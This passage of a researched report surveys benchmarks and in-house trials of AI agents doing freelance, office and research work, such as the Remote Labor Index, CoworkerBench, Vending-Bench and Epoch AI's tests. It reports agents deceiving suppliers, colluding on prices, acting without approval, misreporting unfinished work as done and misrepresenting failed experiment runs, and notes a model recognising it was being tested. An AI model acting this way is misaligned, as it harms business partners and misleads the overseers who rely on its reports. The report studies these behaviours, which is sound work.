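| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The automated judge gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the score that human judges gave it, and Opus 4.8 more than twice. Its score for Opus 4.8 was higher than the human judges' score for Fable 5. Its ranking of the models was still close to the human ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The automated judge could therefore help a developer compare two versions of an agent, but its pass rates could badly mislead someone deciding how much work an agent could take over.

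The Center for AI Safety's explanation is that judging these projects takes the same skills as doing them. To discover that GPT-5.5's bathroom picture did not come from its 3D model, a judge has to open the model in the right program and look around, and agents are still poor at operating such programs. The worker-critic loop may also have made AI judging less reliable. The newer agents revised their work until an AI critic approved it, which could remove the faults an AI judge detects and leave those only a person would see. The published comparison can't separate this effect from a general improvement in how the work looks.

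Mazeika and colleagues expect human evaluators to need more time, and to agree less often, as agents' work gets closer to the professional standard.

### Longer projects were not harder

METR measures AI progress on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. This assumption holds reasonably well for software, but on the RLI, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as human completion time increased.

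The time a project would take a freelancer does little to predict whether an agent can do it, partly because projects differ in kind as well as in length. A skilled musician can transcribe a piece of music fairly quickly, and a person can easily test a video game by playing it, but the agents could do neither. They took minutes to do some digital art and coding that would take a person hours.

The evidence that success rates stay the same as projects get longer is still weak. The professionals reported their own hours, often in round numbers, and the data set has times for only 84% of the projects. Opus 4.8 had 20 successes, only a few in each range of length, so a moderate decline could go unnoticed. On GDPval's tasks, which are more alike in form, models did do worse as the work got longer.

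### Upwork's tests of simpler jobs

Upwork has run its own studies, which give agents easier work and add help from human experts. *Towards Real-World Evaluation of Agentic Work in Freelance Marketplaces* (2025), a paper by its researchers, introduced a set of real jobs and a method for experts to grade and comment on agents' work. A later paper, UpBench, extends this to 322 jobs that clients had paid for. Yi and colleagues chose jobs with a fixed price and a single deliverable, and describe them as simple and well defined.

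For each job, an experienced freelancer writes between 5 and 20 criteria that someone can check in a minute or two, such as a word count or the number of recommendations in a report. The agent completes the job only if it meets every criterion marked critical or important. The agents were basic and had no web access. On the first attempt, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 39.8% of the jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro 19.9% and GPT-5 19.6%.

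On the RLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.8% and GPT-5 scored 1.7%. The gap between the RLI and UpBench results shows how much a headline figure depends on which freelance jobs the researchers select. The scoring also differs, because UpBench gives the agent the grading criteria along with the job. These criteria deliberately leave out taste and polish, and Yi and colleagues acknowledge that meeting them is not the same as satisfying a client.

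Adding writing projects might not have raised the RLI's early scores as much as its makers assumed when they excluded content writing as too easy for AI. On UpBench's 43 writing jobs, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 51%, but GPT-5 completed 14% and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 4%. These were basic agents under a strict rule, and better ones would probably have done well on more of the jobs, but an agent that writes fluently can still miss a client's specific requirements.

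When an agent failed, an expert could explain what was wrong on each criterion and have the agent try again. With one round of feedback, Claude Sonnet 4's completion rate rose to 51.2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's to 32.3% and GPT-5's to 33.5%. Of the failed jobs that got a second attempt, between 18% and 23% passed. Yi and colleagues did not let agents retry the same jobs without feedback, so some of the gain may come from trying again rather than from the feedback.

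Yi and colleagues also calculate when human help is worth paying for. If a method succeeds with probability *s*, costs *c* and produces work worth *V* when it succeeds, its expected value is *sV* − *c*. Adding an expert is therefore worthwhile when *V* is greater than the extra cost divided by the gain in the success rate. With Claude Sonnet 4's gain of 11.5 percentage points, feedback costing $10 a job would pay for itself on jobs worth more than about $87. On cheaper jobs, the client would do better letting the agent work alone and accepting more failures. On very valuable jobs, hiring a person for the whole job may be better, because a failure would cost more than the AI could save. Like GDPval's calculation, this one leaves out the damage a bad deliverable can do.

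### Comparing agents with newly hired freelancers

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) includes only projects that a professional completed successfully. It therefore compares agents with a human success rate of 100%, which a client hiring a freelancer could not count on.

For *Tendem* (2025), Toloka, a company that provides human experts for AI work, commissioned 94 new tasks in sales, operations, marketing and analysis, such as collecting business contacts and writing market research reports. It gave each task to ChatGPT Agent, to a freelancer hired on Upwork for the study, and to Tendem, its own service, in which an AI agent does most of the work and human experts check and correct it. A reviewer rated the results without knowing which system had produced them, using "good" for work that was ready for a client without further changes.

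| | Tendem (AI and experts) | Upwork freelancers | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated good | 74.5% | 53.2% | 40.4% |
| Rated bad | 8.5% | 21.3% | 36.2% |
| Median total time | 16.4 hours | 35.0 hours | 0.1 hours |
| Average price | $69.20 | $48.00 | Subscription |

Toloka's freelancers produced client-ready work only about half the time. If the same were true of the RLI's projects, an agent with an automation rate of 50% might be about as dependable as a newly hired freelancer. However, Toloka's freelancers may have been weaker than average, because the company generally chose the cheapest candidate with a job-success rating above 80%, or a promising newcomer. Toloka also did not tell them whether they could use AI, so their work may not be a purely human baseline.

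ChatGPT Agent had 12 fewer good results than the freelancers, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample of 94. It was far faster than the freelancers, typically finishing in about six minutes, so trying it first would cause a client little delay.

Tendem's lead in quality is statistically clearer, but Toloka was testing its own product and used a single reviewer for each task. Tendem also included a separate quality check before delivery, and Toloka did not add one to the freelancers' work. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of combining people with AI from the effect of having a second person look at the result.

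The cost advantage is also smaller than Toloka's summary suggests. Tendem's median price was $32, against $50 for the freelancers, but a few difficult tasks raised its average price. Dividing the average price by the share of good results gives about $93 per good result for Tendem and $90 for the freelancers. Clients mostly gained speed and a lower risk of bad work.

### What a project lacks compared with a job

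In these studies, someone has already found the client, agreed on the price and settled what the client wants. The RLI's researchers even asked the original freelancers for missing details and materials to complete each brief. In ordinary freelance work, the freelancer has to notice that something is missing and ask for it, and the client may change the brief after seeing a draft.

Brand and Burnham consider the RLI's tidy briefs more realistic for freelancing than for office work, because a freelancer usually knows little about the client's business. But they note that agents in the RLI get one static brief and deliver one set of files, without the back-and-forth people usually use to work out goals and give feedback. UpBench and Tendem include some of that interaction, but only by involving people in the work.

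The projects are also independent of one another, so an agent does each one without the memory, interruptions and responsibility for past work that a job involves. It does not build up a record with clients of the kind the freelancers behind the Remote Labor Index (RLI) had, who had completed an average of 89 earlier jobs on Upwork.

For these reasons, Brand and Burnham would not take even very high scores on the RLI as evidence that agents could replace whole professions. They expect people to spend less time producing the work and more time planning, delegating and checking it. That seems right for a designer employed by a company, who does much besides produce finished designs. A freelancer who earns most of their income from small commissions with clear briefs is less protected from replacement, because those commissions make up much of the job.

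## Simulated workplaces

Researchers build artificial companies to test the ongoing part of a job, which separate projects leave out. Each company has email, chat, calendars and business records. The agent holds one job there, and software plays the other people.

The main attraction of simulated workplaces is that researchers can control the conditions. They can put every model through the same workday as often as they like, and they can change one feature of the company while keeping the work the same. For example, *Workerville* (2026) runs the same 210 tasks in 16 versions of an organisation to find out how the organisation affects the safety of an agent's behaviour. Mistakes also do no harm, because the customers are programs and an agent that makes one an improper promise misleads no real person.

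### An imitation software firm

TheAgentCompany (Xu, Song et al., 2024), an early simulated workplace led by Carnegie Mellon University, imitates a software start-up, with internal websites for code, shared files, project tracking and chat. Claude 3.5 Sonnet plays the agent's colleagues, each of whom has a name, a role and a list of responsibilities. The agent can message them for information missing from its instructions. Twenty people spent about 3,000 hours creating the 175 tasks, which include software development, project management, finance and personnel work.

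Each task has several checkpoints worth points, and in most cases a short program checks whether the agent has reached them. The score for a task is:

score = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × (1 if the task is complete, otherwise 0)

Partial credit is halved, so an agent that earns four of a task's five points scores 0.4, while one that earns all five scores 1. The best of the twelve models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and had an average score of 39.3%. These scores imply that it earned about 48% of all the points but only about a quarter of the points on the tasks it failed, so it was usually far from finishing those tasks.

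Those results are dated, since the models are from 2024 and early 2025. In one odd failure, an agent could not find the right person in the chat system, so it renamed another user to match. In another, an agent asked a colleague whom to introduce itself to next, received a name, and stopped without contacting that person. Agents did better at software engineering than at administrative and finance tasks, which many people would find easier. Xu and colleagues suspect this is because AI developers have concentrated on coding, which also has far more public training data.

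No people attempted the tasks for comparison. Xu and colleagues caution against using the results to judge whether any job is at risk of full automation, because the tasks don't cover all the work of any occupation. Each task starts with a clear instruction, so the agent rarely has to work out what needs doing.

### ORGWorld's nine-hour workdays

In newer simulations, the agent manages a whole workday. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) presents 56 simulated companies, each with nine business systems, 15 colleagues and a handbook. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), each handbook consists of 29 documents. Over a nine-hour workday, the agent answers routine requests while moving a project forward across several departments. Only colleagues can do some parts of the project, so the agent has to ask them in time and carry the results into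 the next step, following company procedure. It also has to rearrange its work as new duties and events arrive during the day.

Software checks the business outcomes, the timing and whether an agent did anything prohibited. An agent solves a simulated workday only if it completes every required duty and takes no prohibited action, and there is no partial credit. Experts reviewed the scenarios, and the developers checked that each one had a solution.

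Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the 56 workdays (equivalent to 39 days), and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 55.4% (equivalent to 31). Of the other 16 models, 13 solved fewer than 20%. If each model had one attempt per day, the 95% interval for Fable 5.2's score runs from about 57% to 80%, so its lead over Gemini is much less certain than its lead over the bottom 13 models.

The all-or-nothing rule makes these scores lower than an agent's success rate on individual duties. If a day has 20 duties and an agent has a 98% chance of completing each one, it will complete them all on only about 67% of days. An employer might keep a worker with that record, depending on what the worker gets wrong. A late reply and a prohibited payment both make the day count as a failure, but their consequences would differ in a real office.

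Wong also gives no human results, so it is unclear how an experienced employee would score. ORGWorld does not test whether an agent can build on what it did the day before, because each workday is independent of the others.

### Promises, secrets and lost requirements

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at how agents behave among colleagues. Its 100 simulated workdays cover 60 occupations, and the technical work is deliberately easy. The agent starts with no assigned task and a folder of the material a new employee would get. It learns the rest from its inbox and its colleagues.

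In one workday, the agent is the programming director of a television station, and a network broadcast displaces a local show. The agent has to update the schedule and tell everyone affected, but it must not offer an advertiser a replacement slot until the sales manager approves. GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, passed every check in one of three runs. In the other two, it did the scheduling but offered the slot without approval. In one of those, it tried to withdraw the offer after the advertiser had received it.

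This inconsistency was common. Astra, the best agent, solved 68.2% of workdays on a single attempt. Over three attempts, it solved 84.0% at least once but only 50.0% every time. The last figure is the most relevant to substitution, because an agent's success on another attempt does not help a customer who has received a bad promise.

On average, agents passed 92.8% of the checks on technical work but only 61.3% of those on keeping confidences and treating colleagues fairly. With more reasoning, they failed to do something required 30% less often, but did something forbidden only 10% less often.

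CoworkerBench also tested human professionals, and those who worked without AI help passed only 6.2% of their workdays in full. But they were new to the company, and their clock ran eight times faster than real time, so Barres and colleagues treat the result as a minimum. In a separate comparison on 27 tasks, the professionals had an AI assistant on most of their workdays. The average agent passed far more of the technical checks than they did, but it had no detectable lead on discretion and fairness. These checks are evidently hard for any newcomer, human or AI. The study did not test long-serving employees, who would know which decisions belong to the sales manager.

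*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) gave coding agents 101 software assignments in a simulated engineering organisation where 26 colleagues held different parts of the requirements. The two leading models passed about 63% of the tests but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held, partly because agents did not return to questions that a colleague had put off.

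Xuan then gave two of the models all the requirements at the start. Their test pass rate rose by about 16 percentage points, but they completed no more assignments. Missing information was therefore only part of the problem. Agents also lost track of requirements they already had. Of the requirements they reported as finished, 31% failed their tests, so a manager who relied on their progress reports would have been misled about what was finished.

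*HANDBOOK.md* (Chen, 2026) found similar lapses when agents had to follow company rulebooks of 20 to 124 pages. The best configuration passed 36.2% of attempts. Some agents carried out a required check and then acted against its result, and others let a plausible request override the rules.

### Vending-Bench

A longer simulation can show whether an agent can keep doing a simple job. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, built *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) to test this. The agent starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine, and pays a fee of $2 a day. It finds wholesalers, orders by email, sets prices and instructs a helper program to stock the machine. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies.

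A formula simulates customers' purchases. Each product has a usual sales volume, a reference price and a price elasticity, which is the percentage change in sales for a 1% change in price. With an elasticity of −1.5, setting the price 10% above the reference reduces sales by about 15%. The formula also adjusts for the weekday, month, weather and product variety, and adds random noise. The agent's score is its final net worth, which is the sum of its cash, the money still in the machine and its unsold stock at wholesale cost.

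Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average of $2,218, but its worst run ended with $476 and no sales. Four of the nine models finished, on average, with less than their starting $500.

The human baseline of $844 came from one person who played for five hours without knowing the simulation beforehand. That person reached day 67, whereas Sonnet's sales continued until day 102 on average, so the two totals cover different lengths of trading. The person thought bankruptcy would be very unlikely in any number of attempts, which is plausible, but a single run cannot show how much human results would vary.

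Most long runs went wrong after a small misunderstanding. For example, an email gave the expected delivery date, and the agent assumed that morning that the goods had arrived. The helper then reported an error because the stock was not there. A person could have checked again later, but the agents often looked for a bigger problem. In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent declared the business closed, found that it was still paying the daily fee, and wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime. An agent running o3-mini began typing its commands as ordinary text and did nothing useful for about 1,300 messages.

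Full memory does not seem to be the whole reason the agents' sales stopped. The agents could see only the most recent 30,000 tokens of their history, but Sonnet's sales stopped, on average, about 51 days after its memory filled up, and GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one. Across the nine models, Backlund and Petersson found a correlation of only 0.167 between the day memory filled up and the day sales stopped, though nine models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

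### A full year in business

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends every run to a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands. The score is now the final bank balance. GPT-6 Astra leads the ranking with an average of $15,515 over five runs, plus or minus $1,074, and Claude Opus 5 is second with $11,182. A collapse like Sonnet's in one of Astra's five runs would have made the spread much wider, so Astra evidently stayed in business each time.

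Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000. The best agent makes about a quarter of that, but an ordinary vending-machine operator might also earn much less than $63,000.

The balance also does not show how the agent made its money. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three models deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 concealed duplicate shipments. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a version with competing machines, in which agents agreed on prices by email. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. A company that did these things could face lawsuits or lose its suppliers, so a high balance is not evidence that an agent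 could safely run a real business.

*AutoVend* (2026) points out that final results alone also do little to explain why an agent succeeded or failed. Some newer business simulations therefore trace gains and losses to particular actions.

### Errors that build up unnoticed

The delivery mix-ups in Vending-Bench produced error messages immediately, and the damage came from how the agents reacted. Bookkeeping errors can stay hidden for longer. Penrose Labs, a New York research team, released AccountingBench in the summer of 2025 to test whether models can close a company's books, which means making sure its records agree with its bank statements, what customers owe it and what it owes suppliers. According to GMA CPA, an accounting firm, the test used a year of financial data from a real company that sells online software. This makes the records more realistic than an invented company's, although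 no one has to rely on the finished books.

Each month's closing balances become the next month's opening balances, so an invoice entered twice in January still distorts the accounts in February unless someone finds it. An agent with a 97% chance of closing any one month correctly would have only a 69% chance of closing all twelve months of a year correctly, even if earlier mistakes did not make later ones more likely. Earlier mistakes probably do make later ones more likely, because the agent has to reconcile new transactions with balances that are already wrong.

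Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* presents the benchmark as a test that AI accountants failed. That verdict applies to the models of mid-2025. By October 2026, Mercor was reporting that AI outperformed junior accountants, and Barres and colleagues cite its article as evidence of progress on technical tasks. Outperforming a junior accountant on separate tasks does not show that AI can keep one set of books accurate for a year.

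### How lifelike the colleagues are

A badly played simulated colleague can change an agent's score. Barres et al. tested this by having three models play the colleagues in 30 of their tasks. The choice of model did not significantly change the pass rate of any of the three agents they tried. They also found that the simulated colleagues broke their assigned rules in a way that could affect a check in only 2.9% of the runs they examined.

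These results show that it matters little which model plays the colleagues, but not that the models behave like people, because all three could share the same unrealistic habits. Barres et al. acknowledge that their simulated colleagues may be more patient and cooperative than real ones. A real colleague may be on holiday, misremember a conversation, or stop answering an agent that asks too many questions.

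Simulation can also make the work harder. In CoworkerBench, a simulated colleague acts only when the agent contacts them, when the agent changes something that affects them, or when the script calls for it. A human colleague might notice an agent about to email the wrong customer and stop it. The simulated colleagues in ORGWorld have even less freedom. Barres et al. describe them as following lines that the designers wrote. This makes the workdays easier to repeat but limits how colleagues can respond to unexpected events.

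### Finite rules and tidy records

As with Agents' Last Exam, automatic scoring requires the designers to decide the correct result in advance. In *AutoBuddy* (2026), for example, the expected outcomes come from the simulated organisation's records and rules, so every problem has an answer in the company's files. Real employees also deal with cases that no policy covers, or with conflicting requests from two managers of equal authority.

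The records in a simulated workplace may also be easier to search than real ones. *WorkWorlds* (2026) compares agents working in environments that experts had prepared for each task with agents that had access to everything the employee could see. With the employee's full access, agents met 68.0% of the criteria instead of 76.7% and reached 72.8% of the relevant evidence instead of 90.4%. A simulation that includes only useful files therefore probably overstates how well an agent would do in a company with years of old documents.

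In Vending-Bench, a formula determines how much customers buy of what is in the machine, so they cannot ask for a discount or request something the designers did not think of. In *Project Vend*, Andon Labs and Anthropic later put an agent in charge of a real office shop, where customers could do both.

### Agents that recognise the test

A simulation works best when the agent treats it as real. Claude Fable 5.2 did not treat Vending-Bench 2 as real, according to Andon Labs' account in 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. The model recognised the test and recalled from the published paper that each product had an elasticity, a reference price and a base sales volume. It took customers' complaints for test questions and suspected a trap when a supplier went out of business. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices, bargained weakly, and finished twelfth.

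The model's suspicions were partly right, since the published description of Vending-Bench 2 mentions suppliers that cheat or fail and customers who demand refunds. The model traded cautiously and did badly, even though knowing the rules might have helped it. The report does not show that suspicion caused the low score, because no one ran the same model without the suspicion.

The same model came first in ORGWorld, so its twelfth place is little evidence that it is generally incompetent at work. The two simulations test different things, and part of the difference in rank may come from how real each one seemed to the model. Recognising a test can also bias a result upwards, if an agent avoids prohibited actions because it expects to be checked. Repeating the simulation would not remove either bias, because the agent could recognise the test every time.

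## Organisations testing agents on their own staff's work

An organisation can test agents on its own work without building an imitation company, because it already has the real files, the unwritten habits and the people who decide what is good enough. Anson Ho relied on all three in February 2026, when he tested agents on his own job at Epoch AI by giving them three tasks that he and his colleagues had already done. He picked tasks that mattered in his job and that he expected to be fairly hard for AI, so the results are a poor guide to how agents would do on his easier work.

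### Three tasks from one researcher's job

The first task was to rebuild the web page for GATE, Epoch AI's economic model of automation. GATE has more than forty parameters, which visitors to the page can change to see the effect on graphs of economic growth. Ho gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the academic paper, the existing page, a description of each graph and the range of each parameter. Claude Code's task was easier than that of Epoch's web developers in that it had a finished page to copy, but harder in that the developers could repeatedly consult the people who designed the model.

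Claude Code built a working site, but its numbers were wrong. It showed growth in world output starting at 5% to 6%, falling to 3% as automation increased, and returning to 5% to 6% around full automation. The real model, GATE, predicts much faster growth. The site also lacked the original page's mode for comparing settings. In Epoch AI's account, Ho says most economists would probably find the slow growth more plausible than GATE's own results, though even they should find the dip odd. An outside grader could easily have missed the error because it made the output look more sensible.

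The second task was a newsletter article about how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025. Ho had already published one, so he told Claude Opus 4.5 which Epoch articles to read for style and asked it not to look at any others. The first draft had no graphs or links to sources and left out some of the survey's questions. It also gave reasons for the forecasters' mistakes that Ho could not trace to any evidence. For example, it attributed their low estimates for a cybersecurity benchmark to a lack of public attention to such tests.

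After Ho commented, the model added the graphs and links but introduced new faults, such as text in the wrong part of a graph. Ho thought weak data analysis, weak graphs and a lack of information about his preferences limited the model more than its prose did.

The third task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to Substack and Epoch's website, a tedious job that takes Ho about two hours. Claude's browser extension clicked on the File menu and reported that no window had opened, although Ho could see that one had. It went on to copy the article block by block, and after a restart it began reading the text from screenshots. Ho gave up and tried OpenAI's browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, which copied the main text but left out some footnotes, made up the rest, and did not use Substack's footnote feature.

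Ho commented only on the article. On the other two tasks, he helped only by restarting an agent or replacing it with another, because he wanted to reproduce his ordinary use of AI rather than find the best possible result.

Three tasks are also a very small sample. Even if Ho had drawn them at random from his job, three failures out of three would be statistically compatible with agents succeeding on up to 63% of it. The trial is more useful for its descriptions of what went wrong, which a benchmark score leaves out.

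Ho encouraged economists, lawyers, mathematicians and others to try the same thing with three of their own regular tasks. *How much of my boss's job can AI do?* describes two similar trials that a writer at the technology newsletter Platformer ran in 2026. In the first, an agent named Claudella took assignments from the writer's editor and wrote the writer's usual section of the newsletter. The writer thought it went "pretty well", but still had the job almost six months later, when the second trial gave Claude Fable 5 the larger task of replacing the boss. Claudella had to satisfy the editor who assigned the work, which made the trial closer to a test of a role than Ho's one-off tasks were. The writer's continued employment is weak evidence about the agent's quality, because a newsletter could have many other reasons to keep a reporter.

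### The Epoch Automation Reports

In October 2026, Epoch AI published the Epoch Automation Reports, a larger version of Ho's trial. Kelly Hong and Greg Burnham gave six leading models 11 tasks based on work at Epoch. The tasks included graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It attempted each task once, without human help.

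The rubric for each task listed the requirements Epoch would use to judge an employee's work. A model's score was the share of requirements its work met, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, at 65%. The best models did relatively well at coding and data analysis and worse at open-ended tasks. Open-weight models struggled even when the task was well defined.

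An average of 65% does not show how many tasks an employer could hand over to a model. If a model did seven of the eleven tasks perfectly and got nothing right on the other four, it would average about 64%, and Epoch could hand over seven tasks. If it met 65% of the requirements on every task, Epoch could hand over none. The results resembled the second case. According to Hong and colleagues, Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

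The requirements also differ in difficulty and importance. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into feasible experiments. In the graphic design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still put so much information into a chart that it no longer communicated its point. An Epoch designer given the same task produced a clean, simple chart.

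GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake when it ran a pilot experiment on other models. It set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, which would have misled anyone who relied on the write-up. An experiment can satisfy many items on a checklist, such as having a clear question, working code and readable results, and still be useless because one setting was wrong.

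Mistakes like this also make work that is 65% right time-consuming to use. Before Epoch can ask a researcher to supply the missing 35%, someone has to check all of the work to find out which parts are wrong. To discover the error in the pilot, a reviewer would have to ask why so many runs had ended without an answer, which a researcher with experience of such experiments is more likely to do.

The verdict that Epoch would reject or revise everything is harsher on the models than it may appear, though. People's work normally gets revised too, and a new employee could ask someone a question halfway through a task. The models in the October test could not ask for help or revise their work after comments. "Rejected or revised" also covers both a report that needs a light edit and one that somebody has to rewrite, and that difference matters a great deal to an employer deciding how many people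 to hire.

### Removing a task that AI can do

Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work, which is good evidence that the charts meet the acceptance standard, since any mistakes would affect Epoch's own work.

Removing tasks that models have mastered holds down later averages. Suppose a model scores 100% on one of eleven equally weighted tasks and 61.5% on each of the others, for an average of 65%. If the evaluators retire the task it has mastered, its average falls to 61.5% although its abilities have not changed. If they keep retiring tasks as models master them, scores could stay near 65% for years while agents take over more of the organisation's work.

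The same practice affects the finding that no task met the standard. If a task leaves the set once a model can do it, only tasks that models still fail will remain. Reporting how many tasks were retired alongside the average would solve the problem. On that count, Epoch had handed over part of one task by October 2026.

In November, Epoch repeated the test with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for employees. Two of them, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Fable 5.2's score of 174 was a record, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The leading score in October had been 169.

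A model can evidently set a record on benchmarks and still fall short of what one small research organisation expects of its staff. The newer models may still have been better at Epoch's work, because a pass-or-fail standard doesn't show improvement below the pass mark. A model that went from meeting 65% of the requirements to meeting 90% would have failed both times.

### What insiders can judge

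Epoch's staff know what its charts should look like, which numbers GATE ought to produce and which experiments are worth running, so they could judge whether work was good enough to release under Epoch's name. Few outside graders could match that knowledge. GDPval's graders are professionals in the relevant occupation, but they see a request and some files from someone else's workplace.

Epoch's sample is small and was not chosen at random. Even in a random sample, eleven failures out of eleven would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 24% on work of that kind. A single attempt at each task also gives little idea of how consistent a model is. All the work comes from an organisation that studies AI, so the results may not apply to a law firm or a hospital's billing department.

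Colleagues also have difficulty judging such work blind, because in an organisation with a strong house style a grader could often recognise a colleague's unsigned chart or article. Employees may judge an agent more strictly because they don't want to be replaceable, or more leniently because they want to be rid of the work. Ho had little reason to want to keep copying footnotes, so his report that the agents failed at it is more convincing.

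A rubric reduces the influence of personal taste because the evaluators must name the requirement that the work failed, but it can't remove that influence entirely, since the same people decide what goes into the rubric. Mixing in work by new employees and seeing how much of it met the standard would test the evaluators independently. If new employees also averaged well below 100%, the models' 65% would look better.

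### Thresholds for replacing a researcher

AI companies have a special reason to try agents on their own staff's work, because an agent that could do AI research might speed up the development of its successors. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties a model's safeguards to its abilities, included a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. To help decide whether a new model had reached it, Anthropic surveyed employees who used its models heavily.

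This threshold concerns a whole job, so high scores on separate research tasks would not be enough to cross it. A survey collects employees' predictions of how an agent would do in the job, without testing one there. These employees know the work and see the model's mistakes every day, so their predictions are better informed than most. But they may have a conflict of interest, because their employer would have to add safeguards if they said an agent could do the job.

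Describing a researcher's job in detail is difficult in itself. The closest occupation in O*NET, "Computer and Information Research Scientists", has 15 tasks, and the first is to analyse problems in order to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software. That could describe almost anything an AI researcher does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a finer list of more than sixty tasks, grouped into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Each task also has a rating for how far current AI automates it:

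| Rating | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful | The whole task |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, for example by looking something up | Works much as before |
| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Does most of the work and reviews everything |
| 3 | Does large parts of the task | Directs it closely, makes the decisions and joins the parts together |
| 4 | Completes most of the task from a general request | Supervises, corrects and approves |
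| 5 | Completes the whole task | Little or nothing |

Only a rating of 5 amounts to substitution. The ratings are Epoch AI's own judgments, which it describes as quite subjective. Even a rating of 5 on every task might not show that an agent could do the whole job, because the task list might be incomplete and the job might change. Some tasks could also disappear. For example, agents that share information in other ways might never need to write each other a memo.

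### OpenAI's research intern

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of having an "automated research intern" by that month. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that does well-defined research work "under human direction" and can handle tasks that would take a skilled person several days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

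An earlier description of the goal was more demanding. A summary of Will Douglas Heaven's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, which draws on an interview with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes a system that could tackle such tasks independently. The summary may not use OpenAI's own wording, so the goal may have changed less than the comparison suggests. Human interns also work under direction, but "under human direction" could mean anything from a short conversation in the morning to constant correction. It would fit a rating of 3 or 4 on Epoch AI's scale.

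The definition does not specify how often the system has to succeed. A system that completes one in five of its multi-day tasks can in one sense carry out such tasks, but few managers would keep an intern with that record. The definition also does not require the system to do everything else an intern does, such as noticing that a result looks strange and telling the team. Although the name suggests a role, OpenAI's announcement is therefore a claim about a class of tasks.

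OpenAI also reported that, over the previous six months, researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Those tasks are a working day at most, shorter than the few days in the definition. An intervention might be a one-line reminder or a rescue, so the figure doesn't show how much of the work the researcher did.

Agents needed less help by the autumn. OpenAI published a follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which also covers how researchers spend their time and what they think of the agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its estimates of how often agents finished a task with no human help:

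| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates roughly doubled for the shorter tasks and almost tripled for the longer ones in seven months. They still varied widely by type of work, with agents completing an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the other 75% of the coding tasks as failures. If the estimate counts only unaided work, some of those would be tasks that an agent finished after a researcher stepped in.

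The published success rates apply only to the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. Researchers often don't assign tasks they expect an agent to fail, which raises the rate, but they assign harder work as agents improve, which lowers it. In its September analysis, OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether each task had succeeded, estimated how long a person would have taken, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Research often ends uncertainly, so the remaining tasks were probably more clear-cut than the job as a whole.

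The classifier could look for evidence of the actual outcome, which is easier than judging the quality of a design. Still, the Remote Labor Index gives a reason for caution about AI judges, because its automated judge passed two to three times as many projects as human evaluators did.

### What 3.1 workdays means

OpenAI's most widely quoted figure is that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August 2026. Jungco (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that this may sound like three additional researchers for every one on staff.

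OpenAI calculated the figure by adding up how long its agents ran, converting the total into eight-hour days and comparing it with the hours people worked. For each human workday, agents ran for 3.1 × 8 = 24.8 hours, about as long as one agent running day and night. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours in total than people worked.

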